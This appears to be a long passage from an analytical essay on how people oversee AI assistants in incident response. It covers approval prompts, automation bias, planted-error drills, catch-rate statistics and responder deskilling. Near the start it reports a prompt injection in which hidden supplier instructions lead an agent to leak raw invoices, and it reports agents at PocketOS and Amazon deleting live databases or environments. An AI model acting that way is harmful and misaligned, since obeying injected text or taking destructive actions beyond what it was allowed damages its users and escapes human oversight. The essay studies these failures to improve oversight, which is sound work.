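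*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested how much a better prompt helps. Eighty volunteers each reviewed 12 actions that an agent proposed in office work. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and several steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

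Each volunteer saw one of four prompts:

| What the prompt contained | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

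With only a short description, people caught fewer than half of the forbidden actions. Most of the improvement came from showing them more facts. Also stating the action's effect ("the attachment was built from raw invoice rows") seemed to help further, but the difference could be due to chance, since the estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer wrong approvals to 4 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people wrongly approved 7 of 30 actions with or without the stated effect.

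Only 20 volunteers saw each prompt, and half of the actions were bad, a far higher share than a responder would normally meet. The result still suggests an easy improvement for incident response, which is to state an action's consequences in the approval prompt. For example, "Restart the checkout database, which cancels the orders in progress" is a better prompt than "Restart the checkout database" because the engineer can see what she is agreeing to.

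The sentence in the approval prompt that describes an action's effect shouldn't come from the assistant's own account, because the responder would then be back to checking the assistant's wording. Hossain and colleagues build that sentence from a separate record of what the agent did. Their software detected 89% of the violations in a separate test. When it misses one, the prompt has no warning and looks the same as a prompt for a harmless action.

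**How far the effects could spread, and whether the responder can undo them.** In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the agent had run into a problem with login credentials and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume. The agent later generated text saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, though such explanations are weak evidence of why a model did something. The deletion took nine seconds and one request to the cloud provider, which asked for no confirmation.

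The backups were on the same volume, so they were lost too, and the company had to use one that was three months old. Nobody had a chance to review this action. A hurried reviewer who knew that backups existed might have approved it anyway, because having backups suggests that the action can be undone. To catch the problem, she would have had to ask where they were stored. When this check fails, the ticket is marked "reversible" but doesn't include the command or the copy that would reverse the action, or the name of anyone who has tried it.

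### One step, a whole plan, or a second person

An organisation can ask the responder to approve each action, to approve a plan that the assistant then carries out, or to get a colleague's agreement as well.

**Approving each step** gives a responder the most chances to prevent a mistake, but she may stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests to run individual commands but reject 39% of the plans it presents. At some point, 62% of users have either turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about a kind of command.

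Most commands are probably safe, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. People may also reject a plan because they want a different feature, not because they found something dangerous in it. Anthropic's experiment provides better evidence. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

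Anthropic published this experiment to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer repairing a live service. Anthropic doesn't state how often the check blocked harmless commands in the experiment, and a check that blocked nearly everything would also score well.

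The automatic check let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers had refused only 6 of those, or about 5%. A tired person reviewing what the check let through would therefore have added very little. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and many incident repairs are such changes. The advice is reasonable because these changes are rarer and the reviewer has more at stake, but the experiment gives no reason to assume that the reviewer will catch the bad ones.

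Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported that they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time, as incident responders usually are.

Asking for approval less often doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of everyday tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved every action separately. Others first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

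The people with rules saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, 20 percentage points less than people who were asked to approve each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. People who had written rules may have felt that they had already done the thinking, but the study compared whole designs and can't establish the reason.

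**Approving a plan** lets the responder judge what its steps are meant to achieve together. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of changed files are the most informative things products ask people to approve, but most prompts show a single command on one line, which is the least informative form. At the online shop, an engineer shown a plan to restore the old version on one server, wait two minutes and then restore the rest could see that restoring one server first is a test of the diagnosis. The engineer might not see this if asked to approve three separate commands.

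A plan can change after a responder approves it. For example, if the old version won't start, the assistant may replace that step with one she hasn't approved. Approval of a plan should therefore lapse as soon as a step differs from what she read. A sensible compromise is to ask for one approval for the plan and a separate one for any step that nobody can undo, which keeps the prompts few and makes each one worth reading. Software can detect departures from the approved plan by comparing it with the log of executed commands.

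**A second person's approval** takes a colleague's time and delays the repair. Its value depends on what the colleague looks at. A second crew member made no difference in Skitka's experiment, and a colleague who reads the same report and finds it convincing probably adds little either. In my judgement, it is better to show the colleague the proposed action and the raw readings before the assistant's explanation. The organisation can reserve such approvals for actions that are hard to reverse or affect many customers. Approvals have no value if they arrive within seconds from people who couldn't say what the command deletes.

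### An outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their costs, was down for 13 hours in part of mainland China. In February 2026, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* attributed the outage to Amazon's own agent, Kiro, citing four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had allowed the agent to make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the person using them and gave them that person's permissions. Such a change would normally have needed a second person's approval, but this time it didn't.

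Amazon rejected the headline claim. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (access rights that someone had set wrongly), and said the same problem could arise with any developer tool or with manual work. The interruption affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

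A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that this and an earlier outage were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the AI resolve a problem without intervening. Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* accepts that a person could have made the same mistake, but notes that the AI made it in this case.

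Amazon and its critics disagree mainly about what to call the cause of the outage. They largely agree that the agent could delete a live environment without a second approval. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests the existing check was inadequate. Amazon is right that better access rights would have prevented the outage, but a misconfigured role is more dangerous when a tool can propose and carry out a deletion within seconds than it was when an engineer had to type the commands.

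It is unclear whether anyone read the words "delete and recreate" before the agent acted. If the engineer read them and agreed, she misjudged the action, and if she didn't read them, no human checked it. The phrase might have reassured a hurried reader, because "recreate" sounds like a way to undo the deletion. To judge the action, she would have needed to know how long recreating the environment would take and what would be unavailable until then.

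Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week in early 2026, and Amazon linked only one of them to AI tools, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In that incident, Amazon said, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". This was a commission error, and the engineer might have avoided it by checking when the wiki page was last updated. Yet Amazon also said the cause was "unrelated to AI", according to Fortune (2026), and described it as a user error whose effects its systems had allowed to spread too far.

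Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported that Amazon had responded with a new approval rule, but Amazon denies introducing one. Such a rule would have helped with the wiki error only if the senior engineer had opened the page too, or had already known that it was out of date.

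## Training responders and measuring what they catch

To measure how often responders catch the assistant's errors, an organisation needs cases where it knows both the right answer and what the responder did when the assistant gave a wrong one. Ordinary incident records aren't enough, because the errors responders miss usually go unrecorded. The organisation can plant wrong diagnoses in drills, replay old incidents, or have other responders rework closed cases.

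### Drills, replays and reworked cases

**Planting errors in a drill.** Trainers break a test copy of the service and give the responder a report that names the wrong cause. For the slow checkout, they could slow down a database query and hand over a report blaming a surge of shoppers. The trainers know the report is wrong, and they can include errors that seldom turn up in live work, such as an invented measurement. But people in a drill expect tricks and have no customers waiting, so they probably catch more errors than they would in a real incident at 3 a.m. The catch rate will be higher still if the planted errors are more obvious than the ones the assistant really makes.

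An organisation can replay a past incident by running its current assistant on it, hiding everything that happened after the alert, and giving the assistant's report to a responder who didn't work on the incident. Any errors in the report are ones the assistant actually made. The responder can't run some checks, such as rolling back a server, because the incident is only a recording. Replays also require incidents whose cause was eventually found, which excludes attacks that nobody noticed.

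**Reworking closed cases.** Independent responders investigate a sample of closed tickets from the raw telemetry, without seeing the assistant's report or the original decision. This is the only one of the three methods that measures what people did in live work, but it also takes the most work. Some of the telemetry may have expired, and experts can disagree about the cause, as the two engineers at Volvo often did.

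A SOC that reworks only a sample of its accepted verdicts has to scale up the misses it finds before calculating the catch rate. Suppose it closed 1,000 tickets last quarter, and its analysts rejected the assistant's verdict in 50 of them. The SOC reworks all 50, plus a random 95 of the 950 in which they accepted it. Thirty of the rejections turn out to be right, and two of the 95 accepted verdicts turn out to be wrong. The 95 tickets represent 950, so the two misses represent about 20, and the catch rate is about 30 out of 50, or 60%. Counting only the two observed misses would give 30 out of 32, or 94%, which is far too high. The 60% estimate is still rough, because two misses in 95 are compatible with anything from about 6 to 70 in the whole quarter, which puts the catch rate somewhere between 30% and 85%. The SOC would have to rework several hundred accepted tickets to narrow that range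 much.

### Planted images in airport baggage screening

Airports already test security screeners during live work. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener presses a button to report it. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to the psychologist Broadbent, who in 1964 discussed similar suggestions for people monitoring radar.

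In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed four years of these tests at one European airport, covering 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. The software aimed to plant an image in 2.9% of bags. One purpose of planting images is to make threats appear more often, since people are worse at spotting things they rarely see.

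The researchers tested how many images it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one. They used reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, which took 214 images on average. A responder may not see 214 wrong diagnoses in several years, so an organisation should score its teams rather than rank individuals.

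Auditors also tested the airport's screeners by trying to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint, and the screeners found them 79% of the time. People who did better on planted images also did better on these covert tests, so scores on planted images did reflect skill at finding real items. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, partly because some of the images looked artificial. A team that catches 90% of planted wrong diagnoses should expect to catch a smaller share of the model's real errors.

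Planted tests can also become too easy. Over the four years the average score rose, perhaps because screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images, and the scores became less useful for distinguishing screeners by skill. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easy images when the average approaches 90%. Trainers who reuse the same five wrong diagnoses every quarter will have this problem sooner.

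### Planting errors in live work

When a baggage screener reports a planted image of a gun, the software tells her at once that it was a test, and she examines the real bag again without it. This takes a few seconds. No organisation should plant a wrong diagnosis in a real outage, because the harm would be much greater. Customers would wait while the engineer pursued it, and she might carry out a harmful repair.

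A SOC can more safely test analysts by putting an artificial ticket in the queue, such as a copy of an old attack with a planted assistant report that calls it benign. The software can block any action the analyst orders and reveal the test when she closes the ticket. Real alerts should never carry a planted verdict. The SOC also has to delete the planted reports afterwards, since an assistant that searches old tickets could cite one as evidence.

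Buser and colleagues mention that screeners who meet threats only as planted images may assume a bag is harmless once the software indicates that it contains no test. Similarly, an analyst who rejects the assistant's verdict and sees no message revealing a test could wrongly conclude that the assistant was right.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on people who supervise automated factories and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures because operators would stop trusting it. She cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. In the Berlin experiments, trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, so an occasional artificial ticket is probably harmless, but several a day might teach analysts to ignore the assistant.

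### What 16 catches out of 20 can establish

Suppose responders catch 16 of 20 planted errors. The observed catch rate is 80%, but with so few cases luck plays a large part. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval, where *s* is the observed share, *n* is the number of planted errors, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

Interval = [*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

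With *s* = 0.8 and *n* = 20, this comes to (0.896 ± 0.200) ÷ 1.192, or 58% to 92%, so the team may be missing anywhere from one error in twelve to two in five.

| Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

A team that catches all 20 planted errors could still have a true miss rate of nearly one in six. Detecting a change takes even more data. If the true catch rate fell from 80% to 60%, a team would need about 80 planted errors before the fall and 80 after it to have a four-in-five chance of noticing, so most teams will have to pool a year of drills.

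The interval also assumes that the 20 results are independent. If ten responders each see the same two wrong diagnoses, the team learns a fair amount about those two but little about other wrong diagnoses its assistant might produce.

### Counting wrong rejections

A responder who rejects every one of the assistant's diagnoses has a perfect catch rate, so a drill has to include correct diagnoses as well. Suppose two teams each see 20 wrong diagnoses and 60 correct ones, and both catch 16 of the wrong ones. One team also rejects 3 of the correct diagnoses, while the other rejects 30, or half of them. The second team is much worse at telling correct diagnoses from wrong ones, even though both teams have the same catch rate.

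Psychologists measure this ability separately from a person's general readiness to reject. They convert both rejection rates into standard deviations on a normal curve and subtract one from the other to get a quantity called *d*′. It is about 2.5 for the first team and 0.8 for the second, and would be zero for someone who rejected diagnoses at random.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, calculate how much a catch rate can change when reviewers' ability stays the same. Their hypothetical reviewers catch 21.5% of errors while wrongly rejecting 5% of good work. If the same reviewers become more suspicious and wrongly reject 20% of good work, they catch 50.6% of errors. A manager who rewards only catches could therefore more than double the catch rate without improving anyone's ability.

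Airports also have trouble measuring false alarms. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000), a plan for testing planted images written for the US aviation regulator, included false alarms and correct rejections along with hits and misses. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate false alarms from live data because the system recorded only how many ordinary bags screeners had stopped, and many of those did contain too much liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray.

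### Approval rate, agreement and speed

Since these tests take work, managers may prefer numbers they already have. The easiest to obtain is the approval rate, the share of diagnoses that responders accept, also reported as agreement with the assistant. In this invented example, an assistant makes 100 diagnoses, 10 of them wrong, and each of three teams rejects 10:

| Team | Wrong diagnoses rejected | Right diagnoses rejected | Approval rate | Catch rate |
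|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90% | 100% |
| B | 5 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 90% | 50% |
| C | 0 of 10 | 10 of 90 | 90% | 0% |

A rising approval rate is equally hard to interpret, because either the assistant has improved or people have stopped reading.

Time to resolution can improve while responders make more mistakes. In the earlier break-even example, incidents got shorter when the assistant improved and the engineer stopped checking, but she made more wrong repairs. In a SOC, an analyst who closes a real attack as harmless after ten seconds lowers the average.

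Counting recorded checks doesn't solve the problem either. Bainbridge remarks that making operators keep a log is a classic way to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A ticket full of copied readings is some evidence of care, but a drill better tests whether the responder would notice a reading that contradicts the report.

### Showing responders the assistant's failures

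Seeing the aid fail protected the Berlin students much better than a warning did, but organisations tend to give the weaker preparation. D'Antonio and Xie gave on-call engineers only brief training on how to read the agent's output and review its changes to the runbooks. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, list training analysts on automated systems among four factors for successfully adopting automation, but they did not test a training course.

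A better first session would mix five or six of the assistant's real mistakes on the company's own systems with correct diagnoses. New responders would decide whether to accept each diagnosis before learning the answer, so that they experience accepting a wrong one. The mistakes should be of different kinds, because students who had seen the Berlin aid miss a fault became better at noticing missed faults but not wrong diagnoses. An engineer who has practised only on vague reports may still believe a precise report that wrongly attributes the effects of a lost cache to extra demand.

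Responders need to repeat the session when the company changes its model, because the new model may fail in different ways. The drills that measure the catch rate can also serve as training, as long as the trainers explain every planted error afterwards and don't reuse it for scoring.

### Bainbridge's argument

Training responders on the assistant's errors assumes that they can recognise a wrong diagnosis if they check it carefully. Bainbridge's paper gives reason to worry that they will gradually lose this ability.

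Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator with the rest, including abnormal situations. To handle these, the operator must diagnose faults, which requires knowing how the plant behaves. People develop this knowledge only by acting and seeing the results, and they recall it efficiently only if they use it often. Automation removes the routine work that provided this practice. When the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so she needs more skill than average, but lack of practice has left her with less. She also takes over without knowing what the plant has been doing, whereas manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out.

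Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators wouldn't have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

The argument applies fairly well to incident response. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) describes how an engineer who has seen a kind of fault before recognises its symptoms and goes straight to the likely cause, while a newcomer has to work from first principles. If an assistant handles all the routine database faults, fewer engineers will learn to recognise them this way. The danger grows as the assistant improves, because while it still fails often, engineers keep getting practice, just as Bainbridge notes that operators who deal with frequent alarms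 get plenty of experience in their normal work.

In *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, Kalache (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to these tools. He predicts that the average incident will get shorter but complex ones will take much longer, because responders will have lost touch with their systems. This is an experienced practitioner's opinion, and he gives no data. His employer also has a partnership in incident simulations, the remedy he recommends.

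Companies could test his prediction by reporting routine and unfamiliar incidents separately. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), an account of automated network operations, comes close. It reports that automation resolved well-understood incidents about a hundred times faster than people had, leaving engineers free to concentrate on new kinds of failure. But it compares resolution times only for the well-understood incidents, so it does not show whether engineers became faster or slower at resolving the others.

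### Evidence from endoscopy

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in the bowel. After the introduction, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

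The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, so the number of examinations nearly doubled. The doctors may have been hurrying, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced adenomas did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below their earlier rate without it. Either the AI was little help, or the later patients and conditions differed in ways the study couldn't fully adjust for.

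A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 30.0% after it was removed.

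The Polish study tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian study tested doctors who had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary. If so, it looks more like reduced attention on days without AI than lost ability, and responders would need a way to stay alert when the assistant is down more than they would need retraining. But thirteen doctors are too few to settle this, and six of them did get worse.

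Spotting a growth on a screen is also rather different from working out why a checkout is slow. Gan and Gan cite research on airline pilots that may be closer. It found that pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills manual flight requires. Nobody seems to have published a comparable before-and-after measurement for on-call engineers or security analysts.

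### Whether assistants teach juniors

An assistant might also make beginners better. It can show a new engineer which graphs an investigation needs and explain an unfamiliar log at any hour. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI scored better on quality measures in later examinations than those trained conventionally, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. In the Norwegian trial, the seven less experienced doctors found growths in 39.5% of examinations while they had the AI, compared with 31.9% before. Their later rate without it was 36.3%, which was not significantly better than their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

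Software engineers learned less with AI in a randomised trial that Anthropic published in January 2026. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, 52 mostly junior engineers did exercises with an unfamiliar library, with or without an AI assistant. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be chance, and scored 17 percentage points lower on a quiz straight afterwards. Within that group, four people who delegated most of the work averaged below 40% on the quiz, while five who asked follow-up questions and for explanations averaged above 65%. These subgroups are tiny, and the more curious people might have scored well anyway.

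The trial measured learning over a single session, not the loss of an old skill, but its results are a concern for on-call training. A junior engineer who reads a finished diagnosis and approves it is in much the same position as the participants who delegated. If she has to predict what the next query will return before the assistant runs it, she does some of the investigating herself.

### Practising without the assistant

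Some professions require a minimum amount of recent practice. Gan and Gan describe the US rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Operators who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before they resume. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings within the previous 90 days. Incident response has no such rule, so each organisation must set its own minimum.

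A better assistant gives managers a reason to pay for less practice. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a modest automated checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. An organisation with an excellent checker detects 99.3% while it works, but stops paying for practice and detects only 21.5% when it fails. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions, which include that skill decays without practice, so they aren't evidence of that decay. The illustration shows how a manager who weighs costs sensibly could end up with responders who can't cope when the assistant is down.

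**Drills without tools.** Hahn, Cherry and colleagues (2026), in *Toss If Perishable*, built two exercises for security students around a data breach and a ransomware attack. The 25 trainees received a ticket, a network diagram and a list of who could open which files. They had to ask for anything else, and in the first exercise they also had to tell a researcher why they wanted it. The researchers reduced the logs to a few readable fields, so nobody needed to know a particular product. The format is promising because trainees practise asking for evidence and giving a reason, the part of an investigation that a co-pilot takes over. The study covered how trainees worked and what they thought of the exercise, but it had no untrained comparison group, so it can't establish that the practice made them better analysts.

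These drills also fit Bainbridge's advice for rare emergencies. Trainers can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies instead of specific responses. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

Bainbridge's other suggestion is to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. An on-call team could do something similar by holding back the assistant's report on one incident in five until the responder has written her own diagnosis. In D'Antonio and Xie's study, where eight engineers handled 232 tickets, this would have given each engineer about six unaided investigations. The software should pick the incidents at random, because people would choose the easy ones. The engineer should be able to open the report at once if customers are suffering.

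No study has tested this rotation, and it will make some incidents longer. Engineers may also resist it, as developers in METR's study did when they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. But the team gets two diagnoses of the same incident, made independently. When they disagree, a reviewer has good reason to find out which one was wrong. The team also learns how long an investigation takes without the assistant and how often its engineers are mistaken, which it can't learn if the assistant always goes first.
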